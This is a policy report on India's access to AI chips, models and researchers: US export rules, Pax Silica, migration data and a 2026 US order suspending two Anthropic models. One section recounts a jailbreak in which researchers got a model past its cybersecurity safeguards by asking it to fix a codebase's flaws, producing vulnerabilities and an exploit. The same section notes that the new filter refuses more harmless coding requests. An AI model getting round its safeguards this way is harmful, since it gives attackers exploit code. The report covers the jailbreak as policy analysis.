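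MP-IDSA argues that the cap may have been half as large. Nvidia also advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which applies when the chip can skip numbers that don't affect the result. The American regulations use a chip's theoretical maximum speed, and at 1,979 trillion the cap is only about 25,000 H100s. But the rule's other limits suggest that 50,000 is right. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts the quota for an approved Tier 2 company at 320,000 GPUs. In TPP the quota was 5,064 million, which equals 320,000 H100s only at the lower speed.

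The table converts the main limits at 15,840 TPP per H100.

| Route | Limit | In H100s | Counted against India's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, all buyers in India together | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Company with national approval, from Tier 1 or 2 | 5,064 million TPP per country by the end of 2027 | 320,000 | No |
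| Company with universal approval, from Tier 1 | 7% of its chips in any one Tier 2 country | Varies | No |

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for approved companies did not count against the host country's cap. To be approved, companies had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its own most sensitive cloud services and satisfy BIS about their owners, suppliers and staff. A company with universal approval also had to keep at least 75% of its chips in the United States and the other Tier 1 countries.

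### What the cap would have meant for India

The cap would not have stopped the IndiaAI Mission. The H100s, H200s and B200s that providers offered to the state pool by mid-2025 equal about 31,000 H100s, just over 60% of the cap. Some of them were probably in India before BIS started counting on January 1, 2025, and others could have arrived in small orders. MP-IDSA also found that most Tier 2 countries needed less than their allowance at the time.

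The cap also would not have ruled out a frontier model as SB 53 defines one. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about two months. The cap would have become more restrictive over time, because it was fixed until the end of 2027 while the largest training runs kept growing.

The private data centres would have depended on the company quotas. With national approval, Meta could have put 110,000 H100s in Jamnagar, well under the limit of 320,000. With universal approval, the 7% limit would have required it to own about 1.6 million worldwide, which is plausible for a company of its size. Google's hub would need 670,000 H100s to fill a gigawatt, more than twice the national-approval quota. Under the 7% limit, Google would have needed to own 9.6 million, more than half the AI compute that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Google could therefore have opened its first phase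 but might have had to wait years for the rest.

Indian companies could have applied for quotas of their own. In August 2026 Larsen & Toubro said it had won an order for a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs in Chennai, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. At the B300's peak speed, which it reaches on 4-bit numbers, the cluster would have used roughly 70% of the national cap under ordinary licences, but only about a seventh of what a company with its own quota could have imported by the end of 2026. So the rule would have made the growth of India's compute depend on American licensing officials, but would not have stopped it.

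Exporters would also have needed permission to send the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. The same requirement would have applied to some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so an Indian company that trained a closed frontier model on Nvidia GPUs might have needed American permission to export it. BIS exempted open-weight models, so Sarvam's releases would not have needed permission at any size.

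### The withdrawal and the rules that apply now

The Trump administration announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", a complaint that fits India's case well.

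The announcement told enforcement officials to ignore the rule but did not formally repeal it, and the repeal took another 18 months. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which parts still applied. BIS had moved some older restrictions on China into the diffusion rule, and companies asked whether these had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). The restrictions were still in force, and in guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that companies with headquarters or a parent in China still needed licences. It added that data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

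The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights. It restores the older licence requirements for countries in three American risk groups, none of which includes India, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. An ordinary Indian buyer therefore needs no American licence for Nvidia's best chips, and there is no national cap.

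India may gain business from the restrictions on its neighbours. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, 2026) that the four Southeast Asian countries had acted as transshipment networks. Patrika (2026), a Hindi newspaper, suggests that the curbs could help Reliance, Adani and Tata turn India into a global data-centre hub. The gain is probably smaller, because American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. The curbs therefore give Singaporean and Malaysian cloud companies a reason to look at India, but give Microsoft no new reason to leave Malaysia.

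The same rule limits what Indian data centres can do with their chips. Anywhere in the world, exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. The limit treats linked sites as one and also covers chips whose owner starts serving Chinese customers after importing them. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

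Rhodium Group expected Chinese developers to rent India's spare capacity for as long as American rules allowed it. Three weeks after Rhodium published that forecast, BIS largely closed this market. The Indian government's idea of letting providers in the state pool sell idle GPUs worldwide also becomes riskier, because 760 H100s is only about 2% of the pool. A provider will have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, since a startup registered in Singapore may have a Chinese parent.

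### Pax Silica

Between the two restrictions, India became a formal partner in American technology policy. On February 20, 2026, during the New Delhi summit, it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the State Department's project for securing the supply chains behind AI. The group covers semiconductors and critical minerals and held its first summit in Washington in December 2025. PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* names the signatories as S. Krishnan, the senior official at MeitY, Sergio Gor, the American ambassador, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state. The two countries also signed a joint statement on an "India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership."

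The timing of the signing had a lot to do with diplomacy. Fortune (2026) reports that relations between India and the United States were recovering after a quarrel over India's purchases of cheap Russian oil, and Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) calls the signing further evidence of a reset. According to Aishwarya Lakshmi T., a trade deal earlier in the year had cut the American tariff on Indian goods from 25% to 18% and eased India's access to AI chips.

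The declaration sets out shared principles, chiefly that reliable supply chains are essential to the members' economic security. The headline of New Kerala's report, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration, Rejects "Weaponised Dependency"*, comes from remarks at the event against countries using trade as a weapon. Membership has not protected anyone from American export controls so far. Singapore was one of the first members, and BIS put it on the November licensing list. In June, the order against Anthropic's models made no exception for citizens of member countries.

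### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer blocks, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do.

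Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and 2:51 a.m. on Saturday in India, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

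The letter cited national security without details. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The government had seen a report in which researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

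Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness of this kind, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

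Later tests supported Anthropic on the technical point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could also write the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both its old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government never published its reasoning and may have known of something worse than the Amazon report, but nothing made public since suggests that it did.

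The order applied to foreigners, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Checking would have been hard even with more notice, because many people use models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig points out that the order would also have covered foreign employees and contractors who reached the models through a customer's internal tools or automated agents.

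### Indians working in American laboratories

The order covered Indian nationals who worked at Anthropic. According to the company's statement, the ban included its own foreign employees, wherever they were. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which is called a "deemed export". An Indian engineer on a work visa could therefore have helped to build Fable 5 and then lost the right to use it. The law normally exempts permanent residents, including Indians with green cards, but Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national" and mentioned no exemption.

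Indian staff at OpenAI, Google and other laboratories kept access to their own companies' models because the directive named only two models. They lost access to Fable 5, as did all its other users. The government could, however, send the same kind of letter to any laboratory. It also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

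Indian IT companies are exposed in a similar way, because their engineers work inside American clients' systems. A client that had to keep foreigners away from a model would have to keep those engineers away from any tool that used it. The 2026 shutdown did not single them out, because Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality and cut off everyone. If companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off Indians while leaving Americans connected, and fewer people in Washington would then press to lift it.

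### How access came back

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported the next day that these were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that Fable 5 was still banned. On June 30 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that neither family of models needed a licence any longer, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This lifted the restrictions on foreign staff as well as foreign customers. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

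Anthropic made concessions first. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. It also promised American agencies earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

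Anthropic is also drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. The scale could make future bans more predictable for Indian customers, but the companies named as drafting it are all American, and its use is voluntary.

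### India's access to Mythos Preview

A few Indian organisations had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier, restricted model, just before the order. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in India and more than a dozen other countries to Project Glasswing. *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Free Press Journal, June 8) reports that fewer than ten Indian bodies, public and private, would use the model to find flaws in important software. None has been identified. MeitY and Nasscom, the software industry's association, had held meetings to ask for access. The programme's partners worldwide had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

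The Indian partners probably kept their access in June, because the directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. They later fell behind some American organisations. In mid-August, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T, Mythos 5 was still available only to selected American organisations, while Indian ones had the older Preview. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, so Indian defenders had a weaker tool than those American organisations.

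### What Indians proposed

The shutdown set off a debate in India, and within two days Stan (2026) had reported several competing proposals in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

Supporters of sovereign AI wanted a fund of Rs 500 billion (Rs 50,000 crore, or a little over $5 billion) a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. Each year, it would buy enough hardware for at least three clusters able to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days. Spending the money would have been difficult. The mission had received only about Rs 401 crore in almost two years, so an already slow government system would have had to handle more than a hundred times as much money annually.

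Others in the same debate called for open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Some users abroad were already switching to Chinese models. Lindy, an AI startup, shifted all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T. These models are cheap, and Indians can run them on their own servers, but their supporters often overlook the risk of running them on American chips. On the day BIS withdrew the diffusion rule, it issued guidance on the "potential consequences" of using American chips to train and run Chinese models. The guidance was a warning, not a ban, but almost every Indian server that runs DeepSeek uses American chips.

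The government preferred domestic infrastructure. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, citing *The Economic Times*, reported on June 15 that the government had asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them. The recommendations could widen the IndiaAI Mission or lead to a new programme. The plan included more data centres in India to keep processing in the country, which protects data but would not have kept Fable 5 running.

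On June 14, Kapoor (2026) reported in *National Security vs AI Access* that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had said India and France were exploring deeper cooperation on AI. An American order to an American company does not cover French models, and Sarvam had already built one of its models on one of Mistral's. But neither country has a developer above the 10^26 line, and both depend on American chips. A joint laboratory would spread the cost of a frontier model but would still need those chips.

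Fewer people argued publicly for continuing to rely on American suppliers, but that is largely what happened. The government had sought to have Anthropic's models hosted in India even before the suspension, and MeitY had lobbied for Mythos. Anthropic appointed a head of applied AI for India on August 13, its third senior hire there in seven months, and began serving Claude from Amazon's Indian data centres. It also has an agreement with TCS to give Claude to 50,000 TCS employees in 56 countries. Businesses wanted the best model for their work, and most seem to have treated the June shutdown as an interruption.

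By early December 2026 the government had adopted few new measures. It had asked NITI Aayog only for a study. The Rs 500 billion proposal came after the 2026–27 budget, and the next regular budget is due in February 2027. Politicians were discussing a smaller national fund of Rs 200 billion, and the plan to favour domestic models in critical sectors was not yet a rule. The most concrete changes came from companies, such as Sarvam's trillion-parameter model and its sale of access to Chinese open models hosted on Indian servers.

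### Which domestic capacity would have helped?

Limits on chip exports take effect slowly. BIS gave exporters 120 days before the diffusion rule applied to them, which left governments and companies time to lobby against it. The GPUs already in India would have kept running, and the damage would have built up over years as they aged and other countries bought newer ones. The June order took effect within hours and left no time to lobby, stockpile or move work elsewhere. Laptops and servers in India could no longer reach the model, although the hardware itself had not changed.

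The difference has narrowed since November. BIS now restricts what data centres do with chips after importing them, and the wording about further notice in its May guidance suggests that it thinks it could control the use of installed chips. Switching off GPUs in Chennai would still be far harder than switching off a model in San Francisco, because it would need the owner's cooperation or a cut in software and servicing. The repeal of the weight controls offers less protection than it may appear to, because the US government stopped Fable 5 with a letter to one company while it was not enforcing the diffusion rule at all.

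The table sets India's main options against the two cases.

| Capacity in India | Against the 2025 chip cap | Against the 2026 model suspension |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs already installed | Useful until they age | Useless without a model to run |
| Chip plants | No use yet, since the planned ones cannot make AI processors | No use |
| American models served from Indian data centres | Useful, since the owners had separate quotas | No use |
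| Open-weight models stored in India | Some use, since they save the compute for training | The quickest substitute |
| Models trained in India | No use, since training needs chips | Useful for speech, documents and conversation |

Serving Claude from Mumbai would not have avoided the ban, which depended on who the user was. Anthropic had to switch the models off on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own.

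Open-weight models would have helped the most in June, although few people in India urgently needed a substitute. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed available, so most users went back to what they had used the week before. The suspension did India little harm. The argument that it proves India needs its own frontier model at any price depends on a much worse case that has not happened, in which the US government withdraws every strong American model at once.

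That worse case is still worth preparing for, and preparing would cost little because hospitals and ministries could fall back on open-weight models. The loss might be small for some security work, since Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report. It would be large for the hardest work, because no Indian or open model can replace Mythos 5, and the organisations that defend power grids and payment systems would be affected first. India could not have closed that gap in 2026 by spending more, because nobody there has trained a model close to that level.

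If Washington restricted chips and models together, India would have only the GPUs and model files already in the country, though it has more of both than it uses. About 20,500 of the state pool's GPUs had no user when IndiaAI last counted them, and even the weaker ones can run a good open model for officials and hospitals. The government could reserve a few thousand GPUs, store tested copies of the best open models, and have critical agencies practise switching to them every few months. This would cost far less than Rs 500 billion a year and could be ready in 2027, which a new frontier model could not.

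## Where Indian AI researchers train and work

People learn to train frontier models mostly by working in a laboratory that does it, and India has no such laboratory. India can stockpile GPUs and open-weight models in case of another American ban, but it can't stockpile this skill. Many of the world's best AI researchers earn their first degrees at Indian universities, but most of them then leave the country. Of the 5,763 lead authors at the leading AI conference of 2025, 28 worked in India.

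### How analysts count researchers

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so analysts count them using public sources such as conference papers and LinkedIn profiles. Most analysts classify researchers as Indian if they earned their first university degree in India. This rule suits India because foreigners make up less than 0.5% of its undergraduates, according to *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface. But it misses Indians who took their first degree abroad, and it still counts graduates who have since become citizens of another country.

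| Method | Who it covers | Main weakness for India |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference | Researchers whose papers passed a selective review | Misses engineers at companies that publish little, and samples contain few Indians |
| Authors and inventors | People behind public papers, patents, datasets and models | Misses people who leave before they publish anything |
| LinkedIn profiles | Members who list two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job | Members describe their own skills |
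| Professional profiles sorted by a language model | 1.6 million technical workers in Interface's study | The model put one in five people in the wrong category in a test of 100 profiles |

India's standing in AI talent depends heavily on the counting method. Interface counts more than 207,000 AI professionals in Bengaluru, over twice as many as in any American city. Its study sorts people into three tiers: those with some AI knowledge, software and data professionals, and the researchers and engineers who work directly on deep learning. India has the most people in the lower two tiers. The United States leads the top tier by a shrinking margin, though the data cover China too poorly to rank it.

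LinkedIn profiles also reflect a lot of short training. Tata Consultancy Services trained about 350,000 employees in AI and related skills in a single year, and Wipro, another IT company, trained about 220,000, according to AI Spectrum India (2026). Any of these employees can enter LinkedIn's count by adding two skills to a profile. They can help a country spread AI through its economy, but very few could train a large model from scratch.

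### MacroPolo's surveys of 2019 and 2022

MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the figures that Indian commentators quote most often. It drew random samples of NeurIPS papers and looked up where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and worked. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports samples of 675 authors in 2019 and 867 in 2022, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. Because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, MacroPolo treated NeurIPS authors as the top fifth of the field.

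In 2019 nearly all the researchers with Indian first degrees had left India. American institutions employed almost 60% of the whole sample. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that 53% of the researchers were outside the country of their first degree, and that China and India supplied more than half of these. MacroPolo's charts put India at about 8% of all researchers by origin. Its other figures give a similar result, since about 29% of the sample came from China and 66% of those had left:

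Chinese researchers abroad: 29% × 66% ≈ 19% of the sample

Indian researchers abroad: more than (53% ÷ 2) − 19% ≈ 7% of the sample

Indians did even better among the authors NeurIPS chose to give talks, whom MacroPolo called "elite". About 12% of them had first degrees from India, second to the United States with 35%, according to IndiaAI, the government's portal. ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India* reported that almost none worked there. The conference chose 0.5% of its 6,614 submissions for talks that year, or about 33 papers, so a few people could have changed the percentage a lot.

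By 2022 India's share of the wider sample had fallen to about 5%, largely because China's had risen from 29% to 47%. But more Indian researchers were staying in India. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that one-fifth of the researchers with Indian first degrees now worked there.

That fifth is only about nine people working in India, since 5% of 867 authors is about 43. With so few people, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from roughly 8% to 32%. The rise from almost zero is probably real, but its size is unknown. The sample also includes graduate students, some of whom may have left since. MacroPolo has closed, and there will be no third edition.

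### What the newest figures show

In March 2026 The Economist repeated the exercise for the NeurIPS conference of December 2025. It traced the education of almost 4,000 authors and counted where each paper's first author, who has usually done most of the work, worked at the time. China had 2,152 first authors, the United States 1,810 and India 28. India's share was 0.5%, which tied it with the United Arab Emirates for fifteenth place. A chart by the bank MUFG, based on the same count, lists only the top ten, ending with Australia at 86.

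| Sample | India's share by first degree | India's share by workplace |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019, MacroPolo | About 8% | Close to zero |
| NeurIPS 2022, MacroPolo | About 5% | About 1%, counting only people with Indian first degrees |
| NeurIPS 2025, The Economist (first authors) | – | 0.5% |

The dash is there because The Economist reported origins only for the largest groups. If India's share by origin were still about 5%, about 290 of the 2025 first authors would have had Indian first degrees, ten times the number who worked in India. The comparison is rough, since MacroPolo counted all authors, not just first authors. Engineers at Indian startups also have less reason than academics to submit papers, so counting papers at the conference probably underestimates their ability. India did slightly better in a wider count by Change Engine, a company that supports AI startups. It had 1.4%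 of the papers at ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and ranked 14th, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research*.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index measures migration more directly, using data from Zeki, a British company that tracks the people behind public AI work outside China. Zeki found 50,460 such people in India in 2025, second to the United States with 220,520. That is about 3.5 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 110 in Switzerland. About 18.5% of those in India have doctorates, compared with 42% in the United States.

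India's net flow in the index was −16.9 for 2025, the largest loss of any country charted. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) repeated the number without a unit, which makes it easy to mistake for a percentage. The chart shows a 12-month rolling average, and nearly every value on it is a whole number divided by 12, so the unit is almost certainly people per month. If so, India lost about 203 more people than it gained during the year, or 0.4% of its total, while the United States had a net gain of about 312.

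The chart's scale for India runs down to −350, compared with ±40 for most countries, which implies that India's losses were once much larger, at hundreds of people a month. The American gain fell from a peak of 325 a month in 2022 to 26 in 2025. The index describes India as "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent", according to ThePrint. Zeki predicted in 2025 that India would start to gain people, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*. The trend fits that prediction, but India had not reached a net gain by the end of 2025.

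Zeki's method probably misses much of the most important emigration. A student who leaves Chennai at 22 and publishes a first paper at Stanford at 24 may enter the records as an American researcher and never be counted as a loss to India.

LinkedIn's broader definition produces a far larger number. *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention* reported that the previous year's AI Index gave India a score of −1.55, meaning a net loss of 1.55 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members. India has well over 100 million members, so its net loss in 2024 was more than 15,000 people, most of them presumably software engineers.

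India received about 6% of the AI workers who moved between countries in 2025, behind only the United States and Britain, according to Boston Consulting Group (BCG) figures reported in Telecom Live's *India posts biggest gain in AI talent share, enters top three destinations*. Its share had grown by 1.3 percentage points, more than any other major destination's. BCG's *Global talent mobility is slowing and shifting* counted 208,000 AI workers who moved, so India received about 12,000. But this counts arrivals without subtracting departures, so India can be a top-three destination and still lose more AI workers than it gains in the same year. Most of the skilled people arriving are also Indians coming home, judging by BCG's *Top Talent Tracker Q2 2026* (2026), which finds that the largest sources are the United States, Britain, the UAE and Canada.

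### The route abroad

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, including Sarvam's. Two of the paper's eight authors took their first degrees in India. Ashish Vaswani, the first author, studied at the Birla Institute of Technology in Mesra, and Niki Parmar at the Pune Institute of Computer Technology. Both went to the University of Southern California for graduate school and then to Google. They later founded two AI companies together in San Francisco, Adept and Essential AI, and Parmar has since joined Anthropic.

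Neither of them attended one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, the small, highly selective colleges that most people associate with Indian engineers abroad. BCG's list of the universities that send the most people into the world's mobile AI workforce includes three very large public universities: Jawaharlal Nehru Technological University with 17,766 graduates, the University of Mumbai with 16,265, and Anna University in Chennai.

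India loses most of its future AI researchers at graduate school. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), India and China both produce more bachelor's graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, and China also produces more PhDs. A PhD student in America gets a supervisor in the field, a stipend, some compute and, usually, a job offer nearby, and few leave afterwards. *Voices of Innovation*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers a group of leading AI researchers in the United States that includes 14 from India and 50 from China. Of all the foreign-born or foreign-educated people in the group, 87% were still at American institutions in September 2022.

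Some well-known AI safety researchers took the same route, judging by the degrees in their published biographies. Aditi Raghunathan studied at IIT Madras, took a PhD at Stanford and now works at Carnegie Mellon University on making models robust to inputs designed to fool them. Sanjit Seshia went from IIT Bombay to Carnegie Mellon and then to Berkeley, where he applies formal verification, the mathematical checking of systems, to AI. Pushmeet Kohli studied at the National Institute of Technology in Warangal before his doctorate in Britain, and led work on robust and verified AI at Google DeepMind. Balaraman Ravindran returned to India after a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts and heads a centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras. Four examples cannot show how common this route is among safety researchers, and the NeurIPS surveys do not separate safety from other research.

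### The $100,000 visa fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for an H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. The fee took effect on September 21. Indians receive about seven in ten H-1B approvals, so Indian newspapers treated the fee as a measure against India.

The employer owes the fee, which applies to fewer workers than the first reports suggested. In October 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that handles the petitions, issued guidance limiting it mainly to workers who were outside the United States and had no valid H-1B visa. Interface writes that the fee also covers amendments and extensions of existing visas, but under the guidance an employer normally owes nothing when a worker already in the country extends an H-1B or moves to one from a student visa.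 The government can also waive the fee in the national interest, though the agency said it would do so only in extraordinarily rare cases.

Under those terms, the fee mainly affects the hiring of IT staff rather than AI researchers. An Indian who finishes a PhD in California can usually work for up to three years under a programme for recent graduates, then switch to an H-1B without leaving the country, so the employer avoids the fee. An Indian IT company moving an engineer from Pune to a client in Ohio has to pay it. An American laboratory that hires a researcher straight from Bengaluru on an H-1B also has to pay, though it can often use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability instead.

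The fee also matters less to employers that pay high salaries. Interface puts the median American software salary at $131,450, so the fee adds 76% to the employer's first-year salary cost, or about 25% a year if spread over a three-year visa. For a researcher earning $1 million a year, which is no longer unusual at the largest laboratories, it adds 10% in the first year.

The US Chamber of Commerce sued over the fee, and the Association of American Universities joined the case. On December 23, 2025, US District Judge Beryl Howell in Washington ruled for the government, and the plaintiffs appealed. Several states and other groups brought separate cases in California and Massachusetts. The proclamation was due to lapse after 12 months, on September 21, 2026, unless the president extended it, so employers filing petitions now need to check whether the fee still applies.

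There is little direct evidence of how the fee affected AI researchers. According to Interface, the share of American AI workers with Indian degrees rose from 15.6% to 19.0% between April 2024 and September 2025, but nearly all of that period came before the fee. BCG (2026) reports that moves between countries fell by 12% among AI workers and 19% among research professionals in 2025, but these figures cover the whole world, and the fee existed for only the last three months of that year. Stanford HAI's 80% drop in AI researchers and developers moving to the United States in one year is too large and too early for the fee to explain.

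Interface reports that Indian student arrivals in the United States fell by 46% in a year, amid longer visa waits, cuts to research funding and proposals to limit how long students can stay. Most Indians at American laboratories came through a graduate programme, so a smaller intake now means fewer Indian researchers there in the early 2030s. This does not by itself bring researchers back to India, because some students will go to other countries instead. Indian enrolment in Germany grew by almost 20%, and a trade agreement that India and the EU concluded in January 2026 comes with easier rules for Indian professionals in 17 service sectors.

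### Reasons to return

Several of the people behind India's state-backed models have worked or studied abroad. Sarvam's founders are Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar. Raghavan took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later spent years on the Aadhaar identity system. Kumar studied at IIT Bombay, took a doctorate in Zurich and worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in India. Suvrat Bhooshan worked in Facebook's AI research group before he founded Gan AI, which is probably the company now called Chariot. People who return from abroad bring habits and contacts that are hard to get from papers. But none of the three is known for leading a frontier training run, and Sarvam's team had to learn most of that work on the job.

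Pay is the most obvious obstacle to returning to India. The government of Karnataka, the state whose capital is Bengaluru, advertises to foreign companies a median software salary of $12,000, about an eleventh of the American figure. Money goes roughly four times as far in India, so the gap in purchasing power is closer to three to one. That salary is for ordinary software work, and Sarvam or a foreign company will pay a good researcher far more. But advertising cheap labour does not help Karnataka attract the few hundred people in the world who have trained the largest models.

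The government's return fellowships are modest. The Ramanujan Fellowship, for Indian scientists working abroad, pays Rs 1.35 lakh a month (about $1,500) for five years, plus a research grant of Rs 7 lakh a year (about $8,000). At the shared pool's subsidised price of Rs 92 an hour, a year's grant would rent one H100 for about ten months. The newer VAIBHAV fellowship pays diaspora scientists Rs 4 lakh a month, but only for visits of one or two months a year. China's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), with generous grants and help with housing, according to The Economist.

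Fellowships on Indian terms can attract researchers in fields where they need a laptop and good students. Large-model research also needs compute, and a returning professor has to apply for GPU-hours from a pool where allocation has been slow. The 4,096 H100s that Sarvam received are therefore a better recruiting tool than any current fellowship, since they let a returnee do roughly the work they did abroad. The IndiaAI Mission is spending more on people at an earlier stage, supporting 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 PhD students. The 500 doctorates would be useful if most of the graduates stayed. *India's AI playbook* (Ray, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief supported by the Indian embassy in Washington, counts recent measures to retain and attract people among India's strengths, but it also describes a high brain drain to Western economies.

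### Foreign laboratories in India

Researchers can also work for foreign companies without leaving India. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Bengaluru in 2005, and Google opened one there in 2019. Both publish papers, and Google's has worked with the Indian Institute of Science to collect speech from across the country, data of a kind that Indian-language models lack. These laboratories train people who later move to startups, as Kumar did.

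The frontier companies that arrived more recently have come mostly to sell. Anthropic's Bengaluru office is its second in Asia. Aishwarya Lakshmi T names three senior hires: Irina Ghose as managing director, Amlan Mohanty as head of policy, and Rajat Pandit as head of applied AI. Pandit's job is to get Indian businesses to adopt Claude. India accounted for 5.8% of Anthropic's customers in 2025. OpenAI also advertised sales jobs when it announced its first Indian office, in New Delhi, that year. Either company could add researchers later, but neither has announced that it will train its main models from India.

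Global capability centres are offices that foreign companies own and use for engineering and back-office work. Bengaluru has more than 880 of them. They pay better than most Indian employers, and their engineers learn to run large systems, though the parent company usually keeps the most advanced work, and the resulting patents, at home. They also compete with Indian startups for staff, since a good machine-learning engineer in Bengaluru can earn a foreign company's salary without applying for a visa.

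### Does India lose when researchers leave?

The brain-drain argument is that Indian taxpayers pay for much of an engineer's education, and an American company gets the benefit. If India's share of researchers by origin were still 5%, and all of them worked at home, India would have had about 290 first authors at NeurIPS 2025 and ranked third in the world, ahead of South Korea with 244. The few people who know how to train very large models are also more useful to one another when they work in the same place, so each departure does more harm than the average suggests.

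That calculation assumes the same people would have written the same papers in India, which is doubtful. Vaswani and Parmar had Google's chips, colleagues and data. In India in 2017, with little public compute and few specialists, they would probably have done something else. India loses less when researchers leave to do work they could not have done there.

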